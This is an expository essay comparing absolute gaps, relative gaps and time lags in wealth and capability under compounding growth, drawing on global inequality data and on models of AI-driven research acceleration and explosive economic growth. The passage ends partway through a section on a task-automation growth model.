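# Relative and absolute gaps in wealth and capability under compounding growth, and when inequality stays bounded

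## Absolute gaps, relative gaps and time lags

Growth compounds when each gain adds to the base for the next. For example, a saver reinvests interest, a firm spends its profits on new machines, and a laboratory uses its tools to build better ones. When people, firms or countries grow this way from unequal starting points, an early lead can shrink, persist or grow without limit. Economists have studied which of these happens, and why, in growth theory and in research on the distribution of wealth. Answering that question first requires a definition of "the gap", because the same process can widen it on one measure and narrow it on another.

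If one agent owns 100 and another owns 10, and the wealth of both grows by 5% a year, they own about 1,147 and 115 after 50 years. The absolute gap has risen about elevenfold, from 90 to about 1,032. The relative gap is unchanged, since the richer agent still owns 10 times as much. The time lag, which is how long the poorer agent needs to reach the richer agent's current wealth, is also unchanged at about 47 years. Whether the gap has grown therefore depends on how it is measured.

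If both instead grow by 50% a year, the ratio is still 10, but the lag is under six years. The difference passes 1,000 in the sixth year rather than the fiftieth.

### The three measures

Call the leader's wealth or capability x1 and the follower's x2. The absolute gap is the difference, x1 − x2. The relative gap is the ratio, x1 / x2. The time lag is how long the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. If the follower grows at a steady rate g per year, then

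time lag = ln(x1 / x2) / ln(1 + g).

For a ratio of 10 and annual growth of 5%, the lag is 2.303 / 0.0488, or about 47 years. At 50% growth it is 2.303 / 0.405, or 5.7 years. The lag depends on the ratio and the growth rate, not on how much either agent owns. The leader keeps growing during the lag, so if both grow at the same rate, the leader has 1,000 by the time the follower reaches 100.

The table shows what 50 years do to the same two agents under four patterns of growth.

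| Growth per year | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Time lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5% | 90 → 1,032 | 10 → 10 | 47 → 47 |
| Leader 5%, follower 7% | 90 → 852 | 10 → 3.9 | 34 → 20 |
| Leader 7%, follower 5% | 90 → 2,831 | 10 → 25.7 | 47 → 67 |
| Both add 5 units | 90 → 90 | 10 → 1.35 | 18 → 18 |

In the second row, the follower is catching up in relative terms, yet the absolute gap has grown more than ninefold. The absolute gap narrows only when the follower adds more units per year than the leader does, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's wealth needs more than ten times the percentage growth to do that. With 7% growth against the leader's 5%, the absolute gap widens for about 105 years, reaches roughly 4,600, and then closes within the next 17. Anyone who looked only at absolute differences would see a century of divergence followed by a sudden reversal, even though both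 growth rates stayed constant.

Under steady percentage growth, the time lag is constant whenever the ratio is constant, and vice versa. But if the growth rate rises with the level already reached, the ratio keeps growing even when the lag is fixed.

### Measures for whole populations

With more than two agents, a summary of the whole distribution replaces the ratio. The simplest is a top share, the fraction of all income or wealth that goes to, say, the richest 1%. The most common is the Gini coefficient, which equals the average absolute difference between all pairs of people (including each person paired with themselves) divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. The variance of logarithms measures how widely the logarithms of people's incomes spread around their average. The related mean log deviation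 is the logarithm of the mean income minus the mean of the logarithms. It is useful because it splits exactly into inequality within countries and inequality between them.

None of these measures changes when everybody's income grows by the same percentage. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call such measures "scale-free" and use variances of this kind to track how automation might shift incomes between workers and owners of capital. In contrast, if every income doubles, the standard deviation doubles, and so does the absolute Gini, which is the ordinary Gini multiplied by mean income.

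Scale-free measures still differ from each other in one respect that matters a great deal for long-run questions. Some have a ceiling. Here is what happens to two agents as the ratio between them explodes:

| Relative gap | Leader's share | Gini coefficient | Variance of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.409 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.499 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 0.499999 | 47.7 |

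The Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1 − 1/n for n agents, which is one half for two agents. When the ratio between two agents' holdings rises from a thousand to a million, the Gini barely changes because the leader already had almost everything, while the variance of logarithms keeps rising. *Global Inequality and Economic Growth*, a World Bank paper (Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner, 2025), notes the same contrast between the Gini, which has a fixed range, and the mean log deviation, which has no upper bound.

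The Gini stays below 1 in every possible history, so this cannot show whether inequality stays under control. Inequality is bounded here if the *relative gap* stays below some finite number forever. In a population of fixed size whose members all own something, this is equivalent to the variance of logarithms staying below a finite number.

Bounded inequality can still be large, since a ratio that stays at one million forever is bounded. The absolute gap can also grow without limit while the ratio stays bounded, as it does for the two agents in the opening example. Unbounded inequality can grow slowly. If the leader grows at 5.1% a year and the follower at 5%, the ratio grows without limit but takes about 730 years to double.

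### Relative, absolute and centrist views

Whether equal percentage growth leaves inequality unchanged is partly a moral question. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm made this explicit in 1976, using two labels that are still in use. On the "rightist" view, inequality stays the same when all incomes rise by the same percentage, while on the "leftist" view it stays the same when they all rise by the same amount. Most researchers take the rightist view, as *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* observes, because economists like to treat the size of total income separately from its distribution.

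Relative and absolute measures of inequality each have an awkward case. Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp (2017), in *Global Inequality*, imagine that everyone's income doubles, so that the richest person can buy two yachts instead of one and the poorest can buy two chickens instead of one. Many people would say that inequality has risen, but a relative measure does not change. If everyone instead received an extra $1 million a year, an absolute measure would not change, even though everyone would be a millionaire and the old differences would look trivial.

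The political labels also depend on incomes rising. In 1931 the sailors of the British Atlantic Fleet at Invergordon opposed a pay cut of one shilling a day, arguing that it took a larger share of their pay than of their officers'. An equal cut in shillings leaves absolute inequality unchanged but raises relative inequality, so when incomes fall, the relative view favors the poor.

Kolm and others proposed "centrist" measures, which rise when all incomes grow by the same percentage and fall when all grow by the same sum. Manfred Krtscha's measure treats inequality as unchanged when half of each additional dollar is distributed in proportion to current incomes and the other half equally. If two agents have incomes of $100 and $10, the leader would get about 70 cents of the first additional dollar and the follower about 30. His index is the variance of incomes divided by their mean.

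In questionnaire experiments cited by Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues, Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell found support among respondents for relative, absolute and centrist views of inequality. The share who thought that adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves inequality unchanged rose substantially when the incomes in the questions were higher, which suggests that people may judge inequality differently in rich and poor societies.

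In *On analyzing the world distribution of income*, Atkinson and Brandolini (2010) argued that economists should reexamine these concepts when they study the whole world. Income differences are far larger across the world than within one rich country, and a choice of measure that seems technical in a national study can determine the conclusion of a global one. They built a measure that treats poverty and inequality in one framework and allows for different approaches to inequality, and applied it to world incomes from 1820 to 1992.

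### What happened to world incomes

The clearest demonstration comes from Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues, who used the World Income Inequality Database to estimate the distribution of income among the world's people in six years between 1975 and 2010. For each country, they generated 1,000 synthetic individuals whose incomes matched the share going to each slice of the population, then scaled those incomes to the country's GDP per person in 2005 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices. The sample covered 77% of the world's population in 1975 and 83% in 2010.

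| Measure | Type | 1975 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Relative | 0.739 | 0.631 |
| Coefficient of variation | Relative | 1.899 | 1.650 |
| Absolute Gini | Absolute | 3,964 | 6,703 |
| Standard deviation | Absolute | 10,184 | 17,518 |
| Krtscha index | Centrist | 19,342 | 28,902 |

The Gini fell by about 15% while the absolute Gini rose by about 69%. The absolute Gini is mean income times the ordinary Gini, and the figures imply that mean income roughly doubled, which more than offset the fall in the ordinary Gini. This global pattern matches the second row of the earlier table. China and India grew faster than the rich countries, but from a base so low that the rich countries still added more dollars per person.

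Policies to reduce inequality inside countries could not have prevented the absolute rise. If every country in 2010 had had Sweden's distribution of income but kept its own average income, the absolute Gini would still have been 6,043, far above its 1975 level. Even with perfect equality inside every country, it would have been 5,569. At 2010 incomes, only more convergence between countries could have brought it back down.

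The relative decline was less smooth than the two end years suggest. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose from 1985 to a peak in 2000 before it fell. The data also have weaknesses, because surveys miss many of the richest people and the study had to use GDP per person instead of its preferred measure, average incomes from the surveys. The study tested its most vulnerable assumption by assigning India and China a very equal distribution in 1975 and a very unequal one in 2010, and the world Gini still fell, from 0.735 to 0.691.

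Absolute and relative measures sometimes move in the same direction. Both rose in North America, and both fell in the Middle East and North Africa, though the sample there is small.

Gradín (2021), in *Trends in global inequality using a new integrated dataset*, built annual estimates from 1950 to 2019 and found that absolute inequality rose almost continuously, with short breaks around global recessions. The trend in relative inequality depends on which part of the distribution the measure emphasizes. Relative inequality started to fall in 1976 on the mean log deviation, in 1991 on the Gini and in 1998 on the coefficient of variation, which gives more weight to the top. On an index extremely sensitive to the very poorest, it rose again after 2005 because the incomes of the bottom 5% stagnated, as UNU-WIDER's *Trends in global inequality* explains. The more recent *Revisiting the trends in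 global inequality* confirms the absolute rise and a very robust relative decline after 2000. COVID interrupted that decline, but the article projects that it will continue until at least 2028.

The newest relative figures come from Garcia Rojas and colleagues, who put the world Gini (on a scale of 0 to 100) at 70 in 1990, 62 in 2019 and 61.4 in 2024. Their levels come from household surveys that mix income and consumption, so they aren't comparable with the 1975–2010 series. They project a Gini of 60.6 in 2050 if countries keep growing as they did in the 2010s, almost no change from 2024. In that projection, the Gini falls for about a decade and then rises slightly. This is partly because China's growth reduced world inequality while China was poor, but starts to increase it as China moves into the upper part of the world distribution. The poorest countries also grow least. A World Inequality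 Lab paper, *Global Income Inequality by 2050* (2025), also projects little change from 2023 under business as usual. If the Gini stays flat while average income rises, absolute inequality rises in proportion to the average.

### Which measure matters for what

Ratios and shares determine how a fixed stock of something is divided. Suppose our two agents each spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, the supply of which is fixed. The follower gets one eleventh of it, whether the two own 100 and 10 or 1,147 and 115, because the price rises with their wealth.

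Bargaining works in a similar way. Suppose the two negotiate over a prize of 100 that both lose if they fail to agree, and each values money by its logarithm, so a given percentage gain in wealth is worth the same to rich and poor. John Nash's standard solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. It gives the leader about 61 and the follower 39, because failing to agree would hurt the follower more. Multiplying both fortunes and the prize by ten leaves the percentage split unchanged.

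The effect of proportional growth on conflict is less clear because it depends on the model. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, the leader wins with a probability of 91% and proportional growth changes nothing. If the odds depend on the *difference* in strength instead, proportional growth alone turns a probable victory into a near-certain one. Differences also matter for anything with a fixed price. After 50 years at 5% growth, the leader can spend 1,000 on a project it could not have afforded at the start and still have more left than the follower's entire fortune.

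The time lag is the natural measure for technological races because it is how long the leader alone has a given capability. A tenfold lead gives 47 years of exclusive use at 5% growth and less than six at 50%. Whether the shorter period is less valuable depends on what the leader wants to do with it. If the decisive steps also speed up with the technology, the leader may be able to do as much in six years as in 47. If they involve building factories or passing laws, which take just as long at either growth rate, the follower is much safer when growth is faster.

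Some people conclude that only absolute levels should count, because what a person can eat, or whether she can pay for a doctor, depends on what she has and not on what someone else has. The follower in the opening example ends up more than eleven times richer than it started, and the leader's larger gain took nothing from it. The evidence gives this argument some support. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues cite findings by the economist Martin Ravallion that absolute gaps between rich and poor tend to rise in growing economies and fall in shrinking ones, and that falling absolute inequality goes together with rising absolute poverty. They warn that holding back growth to contain absolute inequality could greatly harm the poor. However, they do not think that only levels matter, and they regard lower relative inequality as desirable in its own right and possibly good for growth.

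The weak point is the assumption that one agent's gain takes nothing from the other. That is roughly right for goods people can produce more of, but wrong for goods in fixed supply, such as land. In the third row of the earlier table, where the leader grows at 7% and the follower at 5%, the follower still becomes eleven times richer. It can buy more food, clothing and medicine than ever, but under the same bidding rule as before, its share of the land falls from 9.1% to 3.7%, less than half as much land as before. If influence over laws or security against attack also depends on relative strength, the follower may not be able to count on keeping its absolute gains.

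The anthropologist Jason Hickel raises a different objection in *Inequality metrics and the question of power*. He holds that the absolute gap is what matters, both for justice and to the poor themselves, and that relative measures hide who receives the new income. In the opening example, the leader does take ten elevenths of the new wealth while the ratio stays constant. Economics from the Top Down's *Are We Measuring Inequality the Wrong Way?* (2019) quotes Hickel as calling relative inequality a "kind of propaganda" and rejects the charge, but grants that any single number loses information.

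Hickel has a point about what the ratio leaves out, but the absolute gap is a poor guide to where a process is heading. The gap can widen over 50 years whether the follower grows faster or more slowly than the leader. The follower eventually catches up only if it grows faster, and the ratio distinguishes the two cases from the first year.

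## How returns to capability decide whether a lead grows

The examples so far took each agent's growth rate as given. In most models of growth, the rate depends on how much the agent already has. A large laboratory can put more researchers on the next problem than a small one can, but it may also have solved the easy problems already. The simplest equation that allows for both effects is

dx/dt = a·x^φ.

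Here x is wealth or capability, and dx/dt is how fast it grows, in units per year. The constant a describes how efficiently the agent turns what it has into more. The returns exponent φ describes how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement.

Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(φ−1). When φ = 1, this rate is the same at every level, and growth is exponential. When φ is below 1, the rate falls as the agent grows (subexponential growth), and when φ is above 1, it rises (superexponential growth). When φ = 0, an agent gains the same number of units every year no matter how much it has. When φ is below 0, the number of units it gains each year falls as it grows.

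### Two agents under the same law

Suppose the leader starts at 4 and the follower at 1, with the same a and φ. The follower's speed depends only on its own level, so it passes through each level at the same speed as the leader did, some years later. The time lag between them therefore never changes, whatever φ is.

Both of the other gaps follow from the lag. During the lag, the follower covers the whole distance to the leader's present level, so

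absolute gap = time lag × average speed of growth,

ln(relative gap) = time lag × average percentage growth rate,

where both averages run over the years the follower needs to get there. If the speed changes little in that time, the absolute gap is roughly the lag times the current speed. Since the lag is fixed, the absolute gap grows when speed rises with the level, which happens if φ is above 0. It stays constant at 0 and shrinks below 0. The relative gap grows only if the *percentage* rate rises, and that takes a φ above 1. Between 0 and 1, the absolute gap grows without limit while the ratio tends to 1.

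For any φ other than 1, the exact solution is

x^(1−φ) = x0^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·a·t,

where x0 is the starting value and t the time in years. With φ = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the square root of x rises by 0.1 a year. After a century the leader's root has gone from 2 to 12 and the follower's from 1 to 11, so they have 144 and 121. The lag is ten years, because that is how long the follower's root takes to rise from 1 to 2. In year 100 the leader gains 2.4 units a year and the follower 2.2, and ten years at the average of 2.3 gives the absolute gap of 23.

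| φ | a | Year | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Time lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 100 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 → 1.1 | 4 → 1.17 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 24 | 21 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 1.14 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 144 | 121 | 3 → 23 | 4 → 1.19 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 594 | 148 | 3 → 445 | 4 → 4 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4 | 20 | 1.25 | 3 → 18.75 | 4 → 16 | 15 |

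The last row covers only four years because the leader's x becomes infinite in year 5. With φ = 2, 1/x falls by 0.05 a year, and x becomes infinite when 1/x reaches zero. The leader's 1/x starts at 0.25 and reaches zero in year 5, while the follower's starts at 1 and reaches zero in year 20. By year 5, the follower's x has grown from 1 to 1.33.

Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. He argues that some factor the model leaves out must become important before the date of the singularity. The equation can still describe growth for a long time before then, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic.

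### When one agent is better at growing

Now let a differ. If φ is below 1, the starting values gradually stop mattering and the ratio settles at

(a1/a2)^(1/(1−φ)).

An agent whose a is 10% higher ends up with 1.1 times as much at φ = 0, 1.21 times at φ = 0.5, 2.59 times at φ = 0.9 and nearly 14,000 times at φ = 0.99. At φ = 1 the ratio grows without limit.

Under subexponential growth, the effect of a head start on the ratio between two agents fades, while a lasting difference in efficiency continues to matter. An agent that starts far behind with a slightly higher a will overtake the leader and stay ahead, but this may take a very long time because the ratio approaches its limit slowly when φ is close to 1. Suppose two agents both start at 1 with φ = 0.9, one with a = 0.055 and the other with a = 0.05. Their ratio is 1.39 after a century and 2.23 after a millennium, and its limit is 2.59.

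If the leader and follower start equal and the leader has a 10% advantage in a, the time lag between them grows by a tenth of a year every year at any φ up to 1. At φ = 0.5, the ratio never exceeds 1.21, but the follower is ten years behind after a century and a hundred years behind after a millennium.

Above φ = 1, an agent reaches its singularity after 1/((φ−1)·g) years, where g is its initial percentage growth rate. The agent with the higher initial rate therefore gets there first, while the other's level is still finite. A smaller agent can be the first, but in the φ = 2 example, a follower starting at a quarter of the leader's level would need an a more than four times the leader's.

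### Why exponential growth is a knife-edge

The ratio between two agents with the same a stays constant only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is 0.99, the ratio approaches 1 over time, and if φ is 1.01, it eventually becomes infinite. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because φ would be very unlikely to equal exactly 1 if it could be any number.

The eventual outcome can take much more than a century to become visible. With a = 0.05 and starting values of 4 and 1, the ratio after a century is 3.75 at φ = 0.99 and 4.31 at φ = 1.01. In the second case, the leader's singularity is almost 2,000 years away. With the data they normally have, economists could not distinguish either history from exponential growth, so a century of nearly constant ratios is weak evidence about whether φ is above or below 1.

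Ord adds that the choice of equation makes the edge look thinner than it is. If speed is proportional to x·log(x), growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. He finds this plausible where, for example, each researcher becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. For two agents above 1 on that curve, the percentage growth rate still rises without limit, so the ratio between them diverges. The rising growth rate causes this divergence, and a singularity only makes it happen by a fixed date.

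When a superexponential phase ends, it leaves a finite ratio whose size depends on what ended the phase. In the φ = 2 example, if some event in year 4 puts both agents on the same constant growth rate, the ratio stays at 16. Alternatively, each agent's percentage growth rate might stop rising when that agent reaches a level of 20, where the rate is 100% a year with continuous compounding. The leader reaches that level in year 4 but the follower only in year 19. After that, both grow at 100% a year with a 15-year lag, and the ratio settles at e^15, or about 3.3 million.

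### From Good's explosion to a growth law

The best-known argument for a φ above 1 concerns machines that design machines. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process, treated Good's claim as a question about returns in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much additional cognitive ability a system gets when it invests its cognitive work in improving itself.

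Put that way, "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck. When a machine designs a better successor, we learn that x can rise, but not whether each improvement will come sooner than the last.

In a 1985 model that Ord retells, Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years they have completed infinitely many. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but real chip progress has needed more and more research.

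Recent models allow for this by starting from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. Growth is subexponential if the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive. Jones attributed past exponential growth to an exponentially growing population, which technology had made possible.

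Now let A be the efficiency of AI software and suppose that AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives the growth law with φ = 1 + λ − β, so growth is superexponential if λ exceeds β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort".

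Ord objects that this models an *efficiency* explosion, in which the system gets more copies of the same researcher but none of them gets smarter. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on its own intelligence.

Unlike wealth, capability has no natural unit, and φ depends on the unit chosen. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, which suggests φ = 0. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. Measured in strength, the same programs improved exponentially, so φ = 1. Whether the relative gap between two AI developers is growing can therefore depend on the scale. The time lag between them is the same on every scale, because the follower matches the leader's present system on the same date in any units.

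### How strong is the feedback?

Researchers usually estimate r from historical growth rates. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, if software quality has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, this suggests that returns to research are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the two rates and found that software progress was likely faster.

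Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates for three subfields of AI research, with central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give φ = 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today within about 17 months.

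If two developers follow this curve without copying each other, and one is three months behind, the leader's software is at first about 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's. After 17 months the follower is still three months behind, but the leader's software is about 11 times as efficient. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

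The evidence for φ = 1.39 is weak. The 90% intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so for two of the three subfields they include values at which the explosion dies out. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly. If some of the gains credited to software depended on more chips, these estimates of r are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

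The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In Jones's model, λ is normally at or below 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, φ drops to about 1.28 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The acceleration still happens with λ at 1, but it would not if r fell below 1.

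All these figures are for full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while humans still do much of the work. They calculate the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, which is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%, counting every route by which A affects it. In the simple growth law this number is φ. If outside inputs stay constant, A's growth rate rises when the elasticity is above 1, stays the same when it is exactly 1, and gradually falls when it is below 1.

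The total is the sum of the contributions from each feedback loop, and each loop's contribution is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities by 2%, and each 1% gain in capabilities speeds up algorithmic research by 0.4%, this loop contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If past discoveries also make new ones easier to find, with an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If that elasticity is only 0.1, the total is 0.9 and progress does not accelerate.

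For their calibration, they rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, with capabilities measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
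- The response of research effort to capabilities is unknown, so they solve for it. It must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

In other words, one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. One point separates Anthropic's AI models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. With that figure, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, well below 1. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true product even lower.

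The comparison of 9% with 15% is not decisive, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and the same paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The threshold would be about 18% at 2.5-fold and about 7% at tenfold, in which case 9% would already be enough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the effect of each point has probably risen over that time as AI systems took over more research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but do not rule one out in the near future. Their conclusion is compatible with the estimates for full automation, since φ can be below 1 today and rise above it as AI does a larger share of the work.

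*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several fields of research that help each other. It uses a matrix of how strongly progress in each field speeds up progress in each field, including itself. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly an improvement amplifies itself as its effects spread through all the fields, exceeds 1. Suppose software and hardware research each have an exponent of 0.5, and a 1% improvement in either speeds up the other by 0.6%. The eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so growth is explosive, though it wouldn't be in either field alone. If better hardware did nothing for software research, the eigenvalue would be 0.5 and progress in both fields would slow down.

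Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. By contrast, Trammell and Korinek conclude from their review of the economic literature that automating research may not transform growth by itself. They find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically.

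A single company can have an economic loop too. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI, so a lead in capability becomes a lead in computing power. At present, chip purchases depend less on revenue than this suggests, because AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money. A follower with patient investors can keep buying chips despite low revenue.

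### Bottlenecks

A φ above 1 may not last. If progress needs some input that grows slowly, its scarcity can pull φ back below 1.

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and better software does not create more chips to run them on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether this shortage prevents an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experimental compute, or how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, enough automated researchers can make up for a lack of chips, and an explosion is possible. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort no matter how much labor is added. For example, if effort is the harmonic mean of labor and compute (an elasticity of 0.5) and both start at 1, multiplying labor by a million while compute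 stays fixed raises effort only from 1 to just under 2.

An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, but their attempt to estimate the elasticity from data was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues add that it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion.

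Training compute may also limit capability, because some algorithms only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become.

**Human labor.** Even if AI can do nearly all research tasks, the remaining ones may limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a share of tasks that only humans can do and that shrinks as technology improves. In the long run, a 1% improvement in technology raises research capacity by η percent or by μ/(1−σ) percent, whichever is smaller. η describes the growth of effective compute, μ how fast the human-only share shrinks, and σ (below 1) how easily other tasks can replace the human ones.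 With the average λ and β from before, acceleration requires the smaller of the two percentages to exceed 0.72. If σ is 0.5, the human-only share must shrink by more than 0.36% for each 1% improvement in technology. If the share stops shrinking, the acceleration eventually ends, even if the share is tiny. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but Chan and colleagues note that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

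According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from whether their own attempts succeed, but in biology, checking an attempt may require a slow experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "narrow" capabilities, such as improving algorithms, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad capabilities that matter for the whole economy. A developer could then pull far ahead in AI research while its lead in other work grew much more slowly.

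Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by nearly half, and then progress stops until AI can improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts.

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and some problems have to be solved one after another. Epoch AI argues that limits on how much research can be done in parallel could delay a singularity. Ord proves more generally that if every trip around the feedback loop takes at least a fixed amount of time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each trip adds.

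That removes the singularity but not necessarily the divergence. If each agent in the φ = 2 example improves once a year instead of continuously, the leader has 16 in year 5 instead of infinity. By year 10, the follower has 1.9 and the leader has 2.2 million. The ratio stops exploding only if the percentage gain per trip stops growing.

Ord finds this quite plausible. In the path he describes, capability grows exponentially at a human pace at first, speeds up as AI shortens each trip, and settles into a much faster exponential once the trips can't get any shorter. It then levels off near a ceiling. A leader six months ahead of a follower on this path is 1.4 times as capable while capability doubles once a year, and 64 times as capable if it comes to double every month. When both level off at the same ceiling, the ratio falls back to 1.

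### Can one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson applied the same reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When countries grow at the same exponential rate, the US economy stays about eight times as large as Britain's. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output. Doubling the machines would then double production, which gives φ = 1, and any technological improvement that comes with a larger economy pushes φ above 1.

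Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t),

where Y0 is a country's initial output and k is a constant. This is the solution of the growth law for φ = 2, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If the United States and Britain both followed it in isolation, then by the time the American economy had grown tenfold, the British one would have grown by 13%, and the ratio would have risen from 8 to 71. Eventually the leader would produce more than 99% of world output without having attacked anyone.

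The exponent φ does not have to be 2 for a singularity to occur, but its value strongly affects the timing. From an initial growth rate of 3% a year, the singularity occurs after 33 years at φ = 2 and after 167 years at φ = 1.2. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce the vast majority of world output. He thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

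The weakest premise is that a country's growth depends on its own size alone. Michael Kremer found that world population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which gives some support for φ = 2. But useful ideas could spread between groups within that population, so the same law need not hold for each country separately. If smaller countries can trade with each other or copy the leader's technology, their growth depends on more than their own output. Davidson himself finds the objection from copying fairly convincing, and tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology from them.

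## What a delayed start does to the gap

Davidson's scenario depends on one country keeping its technology from the rest. But a relative gap can also open when everyone eventually gets the same technology and some get it later. While growth is speeding up, even a fixed delay widens the ratio. Latham-Proença (2026) calculates by how much in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a note on the model behind a calculator from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

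### When machines become cheaper than workers

In this model, production consists of many tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. A firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Machine costs, adjusted for quality, fall by the same percentage every year, so firms automate the easy tasks first. If most tasks are of middling difficulty, the share that machines perform follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

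Output is

Y = (K/f)^f · (A·L/(1−f))^(1−f),

where f is the share of tasks that machines perform, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A their productivity. As long as people do some of the tasks, each additional machine adds less than the one before, because the human tasks hold production back. When f reaches 1, this bottleneck disappears. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build more of them.

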